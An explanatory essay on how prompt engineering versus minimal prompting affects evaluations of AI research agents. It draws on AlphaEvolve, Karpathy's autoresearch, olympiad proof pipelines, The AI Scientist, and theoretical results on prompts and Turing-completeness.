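# Prompt engineering and minimal prompting in evaluations of AI research agents

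## What a research agent's score measures: the model, the prompt or both

Prompt engineering means writing and revising the text that a language model receives before it answers. In minimal prompting, the model gets only the task, the required answer format and some general tools, without hints about the solution or a strategy for reaching it. When researchers evaluate AI systems that carry out research, the choice between the two can change the result a great deal. This makes it unclear how much the result depends on the model and how much on the people who wrote the prompt.

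An experiment in finite geometry illustrates the difficulty. In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025) tried AlphaEvolve on 67 mathematical problems. AlphaEvolve is a Google DeepMind system in which language models write and rewrite computer programs. One of the problems concerns Nikodym sets. In a finite plane of q² points, a Nikodym set is a collection of points such that every point of the plane lies on a line whose other points all belong to the collection. The whole plane qualifies, and the aim is to leave out as many points as possible. When q is a perfect square, mathematicians already knew how to leave out about q√q points.

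With no hints, AlphaEvolve found sets that left out only on the order of q log q points of the plane. Georgiev and colleagues then reran the experiment and told the system that a set could leave out about q√q points. It immediately found sets that left out a small fixed fraction of q√q points, and eventually several that left out the full amount. For q = 10,201, the square of 101, q√q is about 1,030,000 and q log q about 94,000, so the added sentence increased the number of points left out roughly elevenfold, ignoring constant factors. The sentence gave no construction, but it revealed that the system's earlier answers were far from the best, a fact that only someone who knew the literature could supply.

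In a further run, the researchers gave AlphaEvolve hints from a research paper and asked it to reproduce the paper's complicated construction in code. It did so after a few hundred rounds and slightly improved the construction for small primes. Results on other problems are also sensitive to the prompt. *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (Gideoni, Risi and Gal, 2026) reports that a similar system reached a target bound for packing circles into a square in all three runs with a page of expert hints, and in one of three runs with a bare task statement.

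### The parts of a research agent

A language model is a neural network trained to predict the next piece of a text from the text before it. To answer a question, the model predicts one piece, adds it to the text and predicts again. The prompt is the text it starts from, which can include a question, standing instructions, worked examples, hints or files of code. Because each prediction depends on the preceding text, anything in the prompt can affect the answer.

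A research agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools, so it can propose ideas, run experiments and write up what it finds. The scaffold, which many sources call a harness, is everything around the model: prompts, code, tools, memory and the control flow that determines what happens next. A prompt pipeline is a fixed sequence of prompts that people write to divide a task into stages. One prompt might ask for twenty research ideas, the next might ask the model to rank them, and later ones might turn the best idea into code and the results into a paper. Each stage receives the output of the previous one.

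Andrej Karpathy, one of the founding employees of OpenAI, released a small and very readable example in March 2026. Karpathy (2026), in *autoresearch*, sets an agent to improve the code that trains a small language model. The loop runs as follows:

1. The agent receives program.md, a plain text file of instructions that a person has written, together with the training code.
2. It picks a change and edits train.py, the only file it may alter. It can change the model's architecture, the optimizer, the batch size or anything else in that file.
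3. It trains the small model for exactly five minutes.
4. A program that the agent may not touch scores the result by the number of bits the small model needs, on average, to encode each byte of text held back from training. Lower is better.
5. If the score has improved, the agent keeps the change. Otherwise it discards the change, and in both cases it goes back to step 2.

The scoring program in step 4 is a verifier, meaning any program or person that scores a candidate answer. The agent's search space is the set of all versions of train.py it could write. The loop runs about twelve experiments an hour. Kahn (2026), in *‘The Karpathy Loop’*, reports a two-day run of 700 experiments that found 20 improvements. Applying the same 20 changes to a somewhat larger model made its training 11% faster.

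The agent chose the experiments, but Karpathy chose the file it could edit, the measure of success and the time limit. He also wrote the instructions, which according to Kahn covered what to do, what to leave alone and when to stop. Some critics told Karpathy that the system did little more than AutoML, a family of older methods that search for better training set-ups, largely by random variation or evolutionary algorithms. Karpathy answered that a language model which writes arbitrary code and learns from earlier experiments is far stronger than those methods. Settling such a dispute requires a baseline, meaning a simple method run under the same conditions as the complex one. The count of 700 experiments and 20 improvements does not include a baseline, so it does not show how much the model contributed.

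AlphaEvolve leaves fewer decisions to the model. Ordinary code keeps a population of programs and selects some of the better ones, the language model rewrites them, and an evaluator, typically provided by the user, runs and scores the new programs. High-scoring programs are then used in the next round. Georgiev and colleagues write that the model's rewrites draw on both the parent programs and the user's expert advice. This helps explain why a single sentence of advice can matter so much, since it can influence rewrites throughout the run and later rounds build on the ones that worked.

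### Prompts as programs

People who build such systems often describe prompts as a kind of program, and the idea of programming in natural language is older than language models. In *On the foolishness of "natural language programming"* (1978), the Dutch computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra attacked the hope that people would one day instruct computers in their native languages. He granted that such machines would carry more of the burden, but doubted that they would make life easier for their users, because communicating across an interface is itself work and changing the interface can add work on both sides. He argued that formal symbols are useful because a few simple rules exclude most nonsense. Native languages feel natural, he wrote, because we can easily use them for "making statements the nonsense of which is not obvious".

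In *Prompt Programming for Large Language Models*, Reynolds and McDonell (2021) worked with GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, and proposed treating prompt engineering as programming in natural language. They acknowledged that it differs from ordinary programming. GPT-3 had learned from text by a vast number of writers, so it could continue an ambiguous prompt in any way that one of them might have. Asked to translate a French sentence into English, for example, it might write more French. Reynolds and McDonell advised writing prompts that are consistent with the wanted continuation and inconsistent with unwanted ones.

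In January 2023, Karpathy called English the hottest new programming language, and Conffab's *Andrej Karpathy* (2025) quotes his later description of language models as a new kind of computer that people program in English. Wang (2025), in *Andrej Karpathy on Software 3.0*, objected that engineers who combine prompts with conventional code have far outperformed those who rely on prompts alone. This objection matters for evaluating research agents because people can put their own thinking into a scaffold's code just as easily as into its prompts.

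A prompt resembles a program in some ways. It can list steps in order, set a condition ("if the loss rises, undo the change"), require a check before the next step and say when to stop. In his instructions for *autoresearch*, Karpathy tells users that they are "programming" program.md. He describes the default file as a bare-bones starting point that people could revise to find the version that yields the fastest research progress. On that view, two laboratories could run the same model on the same task and make discoveries at different rates only because one wrote a better prompt.

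A Python program defines every operation it uses or imports the definition from a library, and if a definition is missing, the program halts with an error. But when a prompt contains the line "find a better optimizer", nearly all the content of that step comes from the model. Reynolds and McDonell observe that such a direct request "calls functions which it assumes the language model has already learned". If the model has not learned them, it fills the gap without an error message, often with something plausible, which is close to what Dijkstra feared. Nam (2026), in *Programming by prompting, prompting by poking*, likens the work to poking at a black box that does not respond the same way every time: people try a prompt, look at what breaks and adjust the wording.

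Nobody can therefore tell from the prompt alone how much of a result came from the prompt and how much from the model. A long prompt may contain only formatting rules and no ideas, while the sentence that changed the Nikodym result was short. The same words may also help one model a lot and make no difference to another that would have taken the right course anyway.

### The argument that prompts confound the score

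The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a series of reasoning tests for AI, has applied a version of the argument against elaborate prompting to hand-built scaffolds.

1. People write the prompts of a research agent, or at least the prompts from which everything else starts.
2. A prompt can carry ideas about the solution, a strategy for finding it and judgment about which results are good.
3. A score measures the output of the whole system, prompts included.
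4. Therefore a high score need not show that the model had the ideas.

Premise 3 is hard to dispute, because the verifier in the Nikodym experiment measured the size of a set, which doesn't depend on who thought of the construction. Premise 1 needs its qualification, because models can write prompts too. Reynolds and McDonell described a "metaprompt", a general prompt that leads the model to write its own instructions for a particular task. If a system works like this, the question becomes what people put into the metaprompt.

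The argument depends mostly on premise 2. Georgiev and colleagues support it from their experience with AlphaEvolve, which always did much better when the user was an expert in the problem. An insightful piece of advice in the prompt almost always led to significantly better results. They also remark that the system tries to make the most of whatever advice it gets while keeping its gist. These are impressions from running the system on dozens of problems, and they agree in direction with the Nikodym runs. Georgiev and colleagues give no count of expert and non-expert runs, so the size of the advantage remains unknown.

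The conclusion is weaker than people sometimes assume. A high score alone does not show that the model was original, but this does not establish that the model lacked originality. The conclusion also has little force when the prompt contains only the task and a stopping rule, so applying it to a particular result requires reading the prompt.

### The argument that bare prompts hide ability

Defenders of careful prompting start from the same dependence of output on input, and draw the opposite lesson.

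1. What a model produces depends on the wording and format of the prompt as well as on what the model is able to do.
2. With a bare prompt a model may misread the task, stop too early or settle for a poor answer, although it could have done better.
3. Some changes of prompt turn failure into success without adding any information about the answer.
4. Therefore a low score under minimal prompting need not show that the model lacks the ability.

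Reynolds and McDonell's results illustrate premise 3. OpenAI had reported that a 13-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 scored 22.4 on French-to-English translation without worked examples, using BLEU, which measures overlap with reference translations. Reynolds and McDonell tried to reproduce that score through OpenAI's public service, with a model they took to be the same one, and got only 18.7. When they replaced the prompt with the names of the two languages, each followed by a colon, the score rose to 33.3. The new prompt didn't teach the model any French vocabulary, so the model must already have had knowledge that the earlier prompt failed to elicit. This is one translation task on one old model, but it is enough to show that such a failure can happen. It also shows that a minimal prompt isn't necessarily a bad one, since the better prompt added only the language names and colons.

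Holtzman and Tan (2025), in *Prompting as Scientific Inquiry*, argue that prompting is how researchers discovered much of what language models can do. One of their examples is chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a model writes out intermediate steps. Adding "let's think step by step" to a question improved scores in mathematics. They separate prompt engineering, the search for whatever wording scores best on a given model, task and dataset, from prompt science, in which researchers vary the prompt systematically to test a claim about the model. By these definitions, measuring an agent's score under one heavily tuned prompt is prompt engineering, while comparing the same agent under several prompts can be prompt science.

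The warnings against reading too much into a success and too much into a failure are compatible, but they conflict in practice over what a given piece of help did. "Let's think step by step" could precede any problem, so it cannot have contained the solution to one. An instruction to use a particular theorem is part of a solution. The Nikodym hint falls somewhere between, because AlphaEvolve had to find the constructions but its prompt included the information that better ones existed. Nobody can honestly supply that information for a truly open problem, so the hinted run tests rediscovery and is a poor guide to how the system would do on open problems.

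### Four questions an evaluation may ask

Much of the disagreement eases once an evaluator says what the score is for.

Minimal prompting suits the question of what a model does unaided, ideally with the same prompt for every model compared. But "unaided" is always a matter of degree, because somebody still chooses the problem, the tools, the output format and the verifier. Even with a one-line program.md, Karpathy's agent would start with a working training script and a well-chosen measure of progress.

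An evaluator who worries that a model could assist dangerous research, or who wants early notice of a new ability, needs to know roughly how well the model can perform with the best help. Researchers call the work of bringing out this performance elicitation. A bare prompt is a poor choice for this purpose because it can understate the model's ability. Expert prompts are legitimate, as long as the report makes clear how much of the answer the experts supplied.

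A company that buys a research agent cares about results, so the score of the whole system is the right number for it. Kahn reports that Tobias Lütke, the chief executive of Shopify, left *autoresearch* running overnight on internal company data and got a 19% performance gain from 37 experiments. That gain is the same whether the ideas came from the model or from Karpathy's text file, but the source would matter to a buyer who has to write new prompts for each new problem. If expert users get much better results than others, as Georgiev and colleagues found, a score obtained by the vendor's own specialists will overstate what an ordinary customer gets.

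Assigning credit for a discovery requires a record of who contributed what, which a score does not provide. Georgiev and colleagues credit their best results to the combination of human expertise and AlphaEvolve's computational power. *Evolving Local Corrections for Global Constructions in Combinatorics* (2026), which also used AlphaEvolve, reports that the mathematician designed the scoring programs, interpreted the constructions as conjectures or proof sketches, and supplied the arguments that turned experiments into theorems. The human contribution would be different with an agent that writes its own proofs. Gideoni and colleagues add that a discovery does not by itself show that the search method was good, because the knowledge in the prompt or the starting program may have contributed more than the method. They ask researchers who announce a discovery to disclose that knowledge and the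 set-up of the search.

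## What a prompt can supply in principle

In principle, a prompt can contain a complete solution that the model only has to carry out. Qiu, Xu and colleagues (2024) proved a precise version of this in *Ask, and It Shall Be Given* by showing that a single Transformer of fixed, finite size can compute any computable function if it receives the right prompt.

A Transformer is the type of neural network behind nearly all current language models. A function assigns an output to each input, as addition assigns 57 to the pair 23 and 34. A function is computable if a Turing machine can work out its outputs. A Turing machine is an idealised computer that follows a finite list of rules for reading and writing symbols on an unlimited tape. It can compute anything that an ordinary computer program can. A system is Turing-complete if it can compute anything that a Turing machine can.

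The order of the choices in the theorem matters. Qiu and colleagues first fix the Transformer, together with a simple code for feeding in inputs and another for reading out answers. Someone then names a computable function φ. The theorem guarantees a finite prompt π for that function such that, for every input x on which φ is defined, however long,

readout(generate(π · tokenize(x))) = φ(x).

If the Transformer is given the prompt followed by the encoded input and generates output until it stops, the answer extracted from that output will be correct. The prompt depends on the function but not on the input, and the Transformer depends on neither.

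### How the construction works

Qiu and colleagues prove the theorem by designing a very small programming language and then a Transformer that executes it. Programs in the language run on an imaginary machine with two tapes, whose cells each hold 0 or 1. An instruction can move along a tape by one cell, write a 0 or a 1, halt, or jump to another instruction if the current cell holds a particular digit. This is enough to express every computable function, and a computation that takes t steps on an ordinary Turing machine takes at most on the order of t log t steps here. The rest goes as follows:

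1. A person writes a program for the wanted function in this language.
2. The program goes into the prompt. Most instructions take one token, the unit of text that a model reads and writes. A jump spells out its distance by repeating a plus or minus sign, so an alphabet of 23 tokens is enough for every program.
3. The input follows, in the form of the moves and writes that would have put it on the first tape.
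4. The Transformer generates a chain of thought that records each instruction as it executes it, and whether the condition for each jump held. It has no tape, so it works out what the tapes would contain from the record.
5. When it reaches the halt instruction, it writes the answer between two markers.

A program that flips one digit could have five instructions: if the cell holds 1, jump to instruction 4; write 1; halt; write 0; halt. If the cell holds 1, the chain of thought records that the condition held and that the program then jumped three places forward, wrote 0 and halted. The prompt contains everything specific to flipping a digit, and the Transformer contributes only a general ability to follow instructions in this language.

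Qiu and colleagues point out that the theorem isn't trivial, because a finite Transformer cannot memorise infinitely many functions and a finite prompt cannot list the answers to infinitely many inputs. The computation also cannot happen while encoding the input or decoding the output, because those steps take too little time.

The argument about infinitely many inputs does not apply to a research problem, which usually has only one input. A function that always returns the same text is computable. For any theorem that has a proof, some prompt therefore makes this Transformer print the proof, because the prompt can include it. This Transformer can do anything a computer program can do if given the right prompt, so the existence of such a prompt does not show where the ideas came from.

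### From the constructed Transformer to trained models

The theorem does not show that GPT, Claude or any other trained model has this property. Qiu and colleagues set the weights of their Transformer by hand, and nothing in the proof suggests that training on human text would produce similar ones. The proof also does not guarantee that the required prompt is short, that it resembles English or that anyone could find it.

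Its assumptions are idealised as well. The Transformer calculates exactly and puts all its attention on the best-matching earlier positions, whereas real models spread their attention. Qiu and colleagues show that the number of digits it needs grows slowly, with the logarithm of the length of the input and the computation. Cui, Wei and He (2026), in *Position*, object to such assumptions throughout the literature, and they cite Qiu and colleagues among the works that claim Turing-completeness. A deployed model has a fixed numerical precision and a fixed context window, which is the amount of text it can take in at once. In their view, a proof that lets either grow with the input describes a family of ever larger models.

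Cui and colleagues find that, for a fixed model, a system's computational power depends heavily on the code that decides which text goes back into the context window. If this code replaces older text with a summary, the system has only a constant amount of memory, however long it runs. If the code can execute Python programs, the system is Turing-complete whatever the model is. Many research agents can execute Python, so the scaffold alone makes them Turing-complete.

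Qiao, Yu and colleagues (2026) find a similar division of labour in *On the Turing Completeness of Transformers and Agents*. They prove that no single Transformer with fixed, finite precision can do arithmetic correctly on expressions of every length, even with a chain of thought, but that an agent built from such Transformers, a memory and simple tools can compute anything computable. This is compatible with Qiu and colleagues' result, which allows the precision to grow. Neither paper's result matters much for a particular research task, because no real task has inputs of unlimited length.

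*Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal* (Schuurmans, Dai and Zanini, 2024) studied a trained model, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro. The researchers built a Lag system with 2,027 rules that can simulate any Turing machine. A Lag system is an old model of computation in which each rule reads the first few symbols of a string, adds one or two symbols at the end and deletes the first. They then found a single prompt under which Gemini applied every rule correctly. A simple outer loop moved the model's window along the string.

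Lewandowski, Machado and Schuurmans (2026), in *Universal computation is intrinsic to language model decoding*, repeated this with 1,857 rules and Meta's Llama 4. An automated search found the prompt by trial and error, using the rules the model got wrong as feedback. They then tried untrained networks with random weights. Above a certain size, these networks could also execute all 1,857 rules, provided the researchers trained a separate encoder and decoder to translate the symbols into inputs that produced the right outputs.

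Lewandowski and colleagues conclude that training makes a model more programmable, meaning that people can more easily find a prompt that produces the behaviour they want, but does not give the model its computational power. They add that any failure to elicit a computable behaviour can, in principle, be blamed on the prompt. That may be right, but it is too lenient a standard for judging models, because random networks are universal too and would count as having the same abilities as the best model. The useful differences between models are in how much a prompt has to contain and how hard it is to find.

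### Scores that depend on model and prompt

Let S(m, p) be the average score of model m with prompt p, on a fixed set of tasks and with fixed tools, computing budget and verifier. Let p₀ be a minimal prompt, and let K be the set of prompts that people have tried, including p₀. An evaluator can then report

- the minimal-prompt score, S(m, p₀);
- the best known score, S*(m), which is the largest value of S(m, p) for any p in K;
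- the gap between them, D(m) = S*(m) − S(m, p₀).

The best known score can only rise as people try more prompts, so it is a lower limit on what the model could achieve. The maximum over all possible prompts would be useless because some of them contain the answers, so the evaluator has to state which prompts count. The highest of many noisy scores is also likely to be partly due to luck, so the prompt that produced it needs to be tested again on fresh tasks.

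Subtracting the minimal-prompt score from the score with a fuller prompt does not separate the prompt writer's contribution from the model's. An invented example shows why. The figures are percentages of problems solved.

| | Minimal prompt | Minimal prompt plus hint |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 10% | 50% |
| Model B | 50% | 50% |

The hint, for example the name of a technique, adds 40 points to model A's score and nothing to model B's. From a baseline of model A with the minimal prompt, adding the hint raises the score by 40 points, and so does switching to model B. Making both changes also raises it by 40, though the total would be 80 if the two contributions were separate. Because either change can replace the other, the 40-point gap is a property of the model and prompt together, and no division of it between them is correct.

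A gap of zero is ambiguous too. Model B has no gap because it doesn't need the hint, but a weak model might score 10% with and without the hint because it can't use the technique even after someone names it. The two models would look alike if an evaluator published only the gap.

### The value of a hint in bits

Differences in percentage points can hide how much searching a hint saves. Suppose a model solves a problem once in 1,024 independent attempts with a minimal prompt and once in 4 with a hint, and that a verifier recognises a correct solution. On average it will take 1,024 attempts to get a solution without the hint and 4 with it. The value of the hint is

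log₂(success rate with the hint ÷ success rate without it) = log₂(1/4 ÷ 1/1,024) = log₂(256) = 8 bits.

Each bit of information a hint supplies halves the expected number of attempts. For example, a model might face 256 theorems that look equally relevant, only one of which leads to a proof. If it picks one at random, and completes the proof one time in four when it picks correctly, it succeeds once in 1,024 attempts on average, which amounts to ten bits of search. A hint that names the right theorem is worth eight yes-or-no answers, each ruling out half the remaining candidates, so it reduces the search to two bits.

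An improvement from 25% to 50% is also a gain of about 25 percentage points, but only one bit. The difference matters over repeated attempts. With ten attempts, the model in the example has about a 1% chance of solving the problem without the hint and a 94% chance with it. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) similarly sorts tasks by success probability, with one threshold below which success is practically impossible and another above which the model solves the task reliably. A hint that adds many bits can move a task from below the first threshold to above the second.

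Real data rarely allow a precise value. In the circle-packing runs of Gideoni and colleagues, the two prompts succeeded in one of three runs and three of three, which gives log₂(3), or about 1.6 bits, but three runs per prompt are far too few to trust the figure. If a model never succeeds without the hint, the formula divides by zero, and the data can give only a lower bound. After a thousand failures in a row, the true success rate could still be as high as about 0.3%, at the usual 95% confidence level. If the hint then raises the rate to one in four, its value is at least 6.4 bits and could be far more.

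A hint's value in bits also depends on the model. In the invented table, the same hint is worth log₂(5), or about 2.3 bits, to model A and zero to model B.

A more serious limit is that a prompt can save bits of search without providing information about the solution. Suppose a model usually gives up after a few minutes, and the sentence "keep working until you have checked a complete proof" raises its success rate from 1 in 1,024 to 1 in 4. The formula assigns 8 bits to this sentence too, although, like "let's think step by step", it contains nothing about the solution.

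Two controls can help to tell such cases apart. An evaluator can add the same words to unrelated problems, where encouragement should still help but the name of a particular theorem should not. The evaluator can also give a false hint. If it improves the result as much as a true one, the hint's content probably did not cause the improvement. *Where MLLMs Fail and Why* (2026), which studies models that process images as well as text, measures a model's success on a task with no help on the steps the task depends on, with correct results for those steps, and with corrupted results. It calls the first two scores natural and intrinsic capability, and they roughly correspond to a minimal-prompt score and a hinted score.

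### What it means for a model to have a capability

These measures describe a model's results under particular prompts, but people usually want to know what the model can do. Cognitive scientists face the same problem with infants and animals, so they distinguish what a creature knows (competence) from what it does in a given situation (performance). Firestone (2020) argues in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* that researchers should apply this distinction to machines.

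Babies apparently expect things to fall. When researchers show them objects that float without support, they stare for longer than at objects that rest on a surface. Firestone suggests that they may drop their favourite toys only because they can't control their hands well. Researchers also wondered whether chimpanzees fail to learn speech only because their vocal tracts are unsuitable, so they tried to teach a chimpanzee called Nim sign language. Nim learned some words and short phrases but never acquired the grammar. Since signing doesn't require a vocal tract, his failure made it more likely that chimpanzees lack the ability to learn grammar.

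On this view, a badly worded prompt is an obstacle like clumsy hands, and a better prompt gives a fairer test. In both experiments, the help did not teach the knowledge under test, a condition that is easy to miss when the subject is a language model. The floating objects, for example, did not teach the babies that things fall. A prompt that explains the output format removes an obstacle, but one that supplies the key idea of a proof teaches part of what is being tested. Firestone's distinction supports only the first kind of help.

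Harding and Sharadin, in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, try to draw this line with a definition. They believe that most people in machine learning rely on a simple one, in which a model can do X if it reliably does X under some set of conditions, including some prompt. This definition counts abilities that a poor prompt hides, but it also counts successes that happen by coincidence. If a user tells a model to answer 57 whatever the question is, and then asks for the sum of 23 and 34, the model will be right without having added anything. Similarly, a model given a finished proof in its prompt can repeat the proof without having worked it out.

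Harding and Sharadin therefore add a condition. Roughly, a model can do X if there are conditions under which it would reliably succeed at X if it "tried". Trying, in their sense, requires no intentions or consciousness. A model tries to do X when the best explanation of its output is that the output is directed at doing X. Their behavioural test is that the output should change when the input changes in a way that matters to X, and stay the same when the change doesn't matter. A model that is really adding will change its answer if 23 becomes 24 but not if "plus" replaces the plus sign. The model told to say 57 fails because it gives that answer to every sum.

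On this account, an evaluator runs many questions under several sets of conditions and discards outputs that do not count as attempts. The model has the capability if it reliably succeeds in the remaining attempts under at least one set of conditions. Harding and Sharadin accept that the best prompt may differ between models, and think a fair comparison should use the best one for each. The requirement that outputs count as attempts is meant to exclude prompts that give the model the answer.

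Their account also lets us sort prompts by what they improve. Worked examples can get a model to attempt the right task, while an instruction to reason step by step raises the chance that an attempt succeeds. A minimal-prompt score doesn't distinguish a model that misreads the task from one that attempts it and fails, since both score zero.

For research agents, the test works best on hints that contain a method. An evaluator can replace the correct construction in a prompt with a subtly wrong one. If the agent writes out the wrong one, it was probably transcribing before as well. The test is much harder to apply to the Nikodym hint, which contained no construction. AlphaEvolve had to search for a construction with or without the hint, so both runs would count as attempts. Harding and Sharadin's condition rules out copying, but it doesn't measure partial help.

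Discoveries are also hard to use as evidence of reliability, because a claim about reliability needs many similar questions, and an open problem is a single question whose answer nobody knows. Harding and Sharadin themselves list novel scientific and mathematical discovery among the capabilities that seem unsuited to any benchmark fixed in advance. One success can show that a model and prompt together found something, but showing that the model has an ability to make discoveries takes a series of problems, with similar help on each.

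*The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) defines a capability more strictly, by the average score over a distribution of questions and prompts, and requires the score to hold under small changes in wording. A model that succeeds under only one carefully tuned prompt would lack the capability under this definition, though it might have it under Harding and Sharadin's. The paper calls an ability latent if prompting or similar steering can bring it out, and absent if the model would need more training. An average score is useful for estimating what ordinary users will get, but less so for safety evaluations, which need the best score.

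### Whether "raw capability" has a clear meaning

A language model produces nothing until it has some text, or at least a starting symbol, to continue. People who favour minimal prompts often say they want to measure a model's raw capability, free of human help, but that phrase has no clear literal meaning. Even a one-line request is a prompt, and there are many possible one-line requests. In the terms used above, S(m, p) always has two arguments, even when p is not stated.

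A bare prompt isn't neutral between models either. Lewandowski and colleagues describe the further training that developers give a model as a way to spare users from prompt engineering. A developer may have trained one model to plan, check its work and persist without a reminder, while another needs a paragraph of instructions to do the same. A minimal prompt then favors the first model. This is reasonable for comparing finished products, but it doesn't compare the two models without human help, because the first received that help in training.

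The boundary of the model is also partly a matter of convention. Harding and Sharadin identify a language model with the mathematical function that its trained weights compute, and treat the prompt and the rest of the scaffold as test conditions. But they also suggest that whatever stays fixed across all evaluations may count as part of the model, and that a very complex scaffold is best treated as creating a new model. By that standard, a research agent that always runs with the same fifty pages of instructions is a separate system, and its score measures that system well but is a poor guide to the model inside it.

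Models can still be meaningfully compared even though their performance depends on the prompt. A car's fuel consumption always depends on the speed and the road, but buyers still learn a lot from a standard driving test. If one model beats another under every prompt in a broad and clearly described set, it is fair to call it more capable on those tasks. If the ranking changes with the prompt, no further fact about raw capability would settle which model is better.

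A workable alternative to calling a prompt "minimal" is to state what its writer had to know. Anyone can write "check your result before you stop" without having thought about the problem. Recommending a technique takes some knowledge of the field, and only someone who has already solved the problem, or read a solution, can describe the decisive step. A score from a prompt that contains only the first kind of advice comes close to what people mean by raw capability, even if the prompt is several pages long.

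## What published prompts and disclosure forms contain

A reader needs to see a prompt to judge what its writer had to know. Several developers of research agents have published their prompts, often with the surrounding code. The content of these prompts falls into six kinds: the task statement, the output format, a research procedure, quality standards, domain knowledge, and ideas for the solution. Procedures and quality standards usually apply to many problems. Domain knowledge and solution ideas need the closest reading, because a writer who supplies them can be doing part of the work that the score is supposed to measure.

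### Hints about method in an olympiad pipeline

The International Mathematical Olympiad is an annual contest for school students, with six problems that require rigorous solutions. Days after the release of the 2025 problems, Huang and Yang (2025), in *Gemini 2.5 Pro Capable of Winning Gold at IMO 2025*, reported that Google's general-purpose model had solved five of the six. They chose new problems so that the model could not have seen the solutions in training. Their prompt pipeline works as follows:

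1. The model attempts the problem several times.
2. It reviews and improves each attempt. Gemini could spend at most 32,768 tokens on reasoning at a time and almost always used them all, so this step gives it a second allowance.
3. The same model, under a different prompt, acts as verifier and lists the errors and gaps in the solution.
4. It checks that list, because the verifier sometimes objects to steps that are fine.
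5. It corrects the solution, which then goes back to step 3.
6. The pipeline accepts a solution that passes the verifier five times, and rejects one whose serious faults persist.

Huang and Yang print their solver and verifier prompts in full. The solver's prompt consists almost entirely of format and quality standards. A correct answer reached by flawed reasoning counts as a failure, and a model that cannot finish should present only the partial results it can prove. The verifier's prompt assigns it the role of a strict grader who reports errors without repairing them. Anyone who has marked proofs could have written these instructions without seeing the 2025 problems.

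For two problems, however, Huang and Yang added a sentence right after the problem statement that suggested a very general idea for the solution. Problem 1 asks how many lines of a certain type can occur in a covering of a triangular grid, for every grid size n ≥ 3, and the added sentence was "Let us try to solve the problem by induction." For Problem 2, about two intersecting circles, they suggested analytic geometry, that is, turning the figure into coordinates and equations.

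Huang and Yang disclosed the hints and defended them. They argued that induction is a standard method for statements about all positive integers, so a system with many agents would assign at least one of them to try it anyway. On this view, the hint saves computing time and adds nothing essential. The defence is reasonable for methods this common. If eight general methods looked equally promising, naming the right one would supply three bits of information, in the terms used earlier. The defence would be much weaker for a hint that named an obscure theorem, since few systems would assign an agent to try it.

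A later experiment showed that the model could solve both problems without the hints, which the printed prompts alone could not establish. For the third version of the paper, Huang and Yang deleted the two sentences containing the hints, changed nothing else in the code and again obtained solutions to both problems, but with more computation. How much the hints had helped is less clear. The extra computation could mean twice as many attempts or a hundred times as many, so the hints could have been worth one bit or nearly seven. In the fourth version, Huang and Yang solved the same five problems without hints using xAI's Grok-4 and OpenAI's GPT-5 as well.

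The operator's skill may also have mattered at first. *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold*, a blog post on that summer's results, quotes a comment, apparently from the researchers, saying that the prompts were "very general" and that an automatic agent would follow, but that a person without mathematical training would not easily get the same score. If so, some of the human contribution was not in the published prompts.

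The automatic version provides better evidence. MathArena, a project that tests language models on new mathematics competitions, ran the public code on a 2025 contest for university students that took place after the code's release. Huang and Yang report that Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 94.5% with the pipeline and 57.7% without it. The code could not have contained hints for the contest's problems, so the gain probably came from the general procedure, the quality standards and the extra computing time. However, users can add their own prompts, and an example in the documentation passes "use_induction" and "focus_on_geometry". A run described only as using the public pipeline may therefore have included hints.

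A published prompt also does not show how many drafts preceded it. Huang and Yang say they had been using their verifier and monitoring its performance since well before the olympiad, so the wording they print is presumably what they kept after that period of use. Google disclosed even less about its own gold-medal system. In an announcement quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, it said the instructions included "some general hints and tips on how to approach IMO problems". That could describe Huang and Yang's standards of rigour, their hint about induction or something more specific.

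### The AI Scientist's templates and stages

The AI Scientist, built by the Tokyo company Sakana AI with university researchers, produces whole machine learning papers and has a much larger scaffold. *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research* (Lu, Lu et al., 2026) describes two forms of the system. Both generate ideas, run experiments, and write and review a manuscript, but people make different decisions in advance for each.

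| Decision | With a code template | Template-free |
|---|---|---|
| Topic | The experiment in the template | A subfield or theme that the user names |
| Starting code | A person writes it | The model writes it |
| Form of an idea | A variation on earlier ideas, with a plan and self-assigned scores for interest, novelty and feasibility | A short proposal with a problem, a new method and an expected outcome |
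| Order of work | Up to five experiments in sequence, which the model plans | Four fixed stages, each with its own search |
| Limits | Two hours per experiment and four attempts at repair | One hour per experiment and a stopping rule for each stage |

A template is a working program that trains a model with a popular algorithm on a standard benchmark. One template trains a small Transformer on the works of Shakespeare. The person who supplies the template has already chosen a question on which a small experiment can produce a result that looks publishable, and has shown the agent how to code such an experiment. The template therefore provides domain knowledge that is absent from the prompt's sentences. The best-known of those sentences gives the agent the role of an "ambitious AI PhD student" who wants to publish a significant paper, and contains no knowledge of the topic.

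The template-free form removes the starting code and adds more procedure. *Inside the Autonomous AI Scientist Featured in Nature*, a guide to the released code, shows that the four stages are written into the program that manages the experiments:

1. Get any implementation of the idea working.
2. Tune its settings until training is stable and the code runs on at least two datasets.
3. Carry out the main research plan.
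4. Run ablations, which means removing parts of the method one at a time to see which of them matter.

Within each stage the system builds a tree of experiments. The model writes a script and runs it, and later attempts may repair a script that failed or improve one that worked. A language model picks the most promising result of each stage, and the next stage starts from there.

These stages are steps that a careful researcher would follow without being told, and they contain no ideas for any particular paper. Readers can't tell from the code whether the model would follow them unprompted, because the scaffold always requires them. A sensible ablation study in a paper is therefore weak evidence that the model understands why ablations are useful.

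The code also shows that a rule enforced by a program is more binding than one stated in a prompt. The prompt for generating ideas includes a request to search the literature at least once before settling on an idea, which a model might ignore. The prompt for figures forbids invented data, but the scaffold also withholds the headline results from the model that writes the plotting script, so the script has to load the numbers from saved files. The guide recommends this kind of constraint over a request to the model, and its effect is also easier for an evaluator to predict.

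In the system's best-known test, people selected its outputs as well as writing the scaffold. With the organisers' consent, Lu and colleagues submitted three of its papers to a workshop at ICLR, a leading machine learning conference. They gave the template-free system the workshop's theme, the limitations of deep learning, and picked the most promising outputs by hand at every stage. They chose manuscripts whose ideas fitted the theme, whose code correctly implemented the idea, and whose formatting was right. Nobody edited the text or the code. One paper scored 6, 7 and 6, above the average acceptance threshold at a workshop that accepted 70% of submissions, and Lu and colleagues withdrew it as planned.

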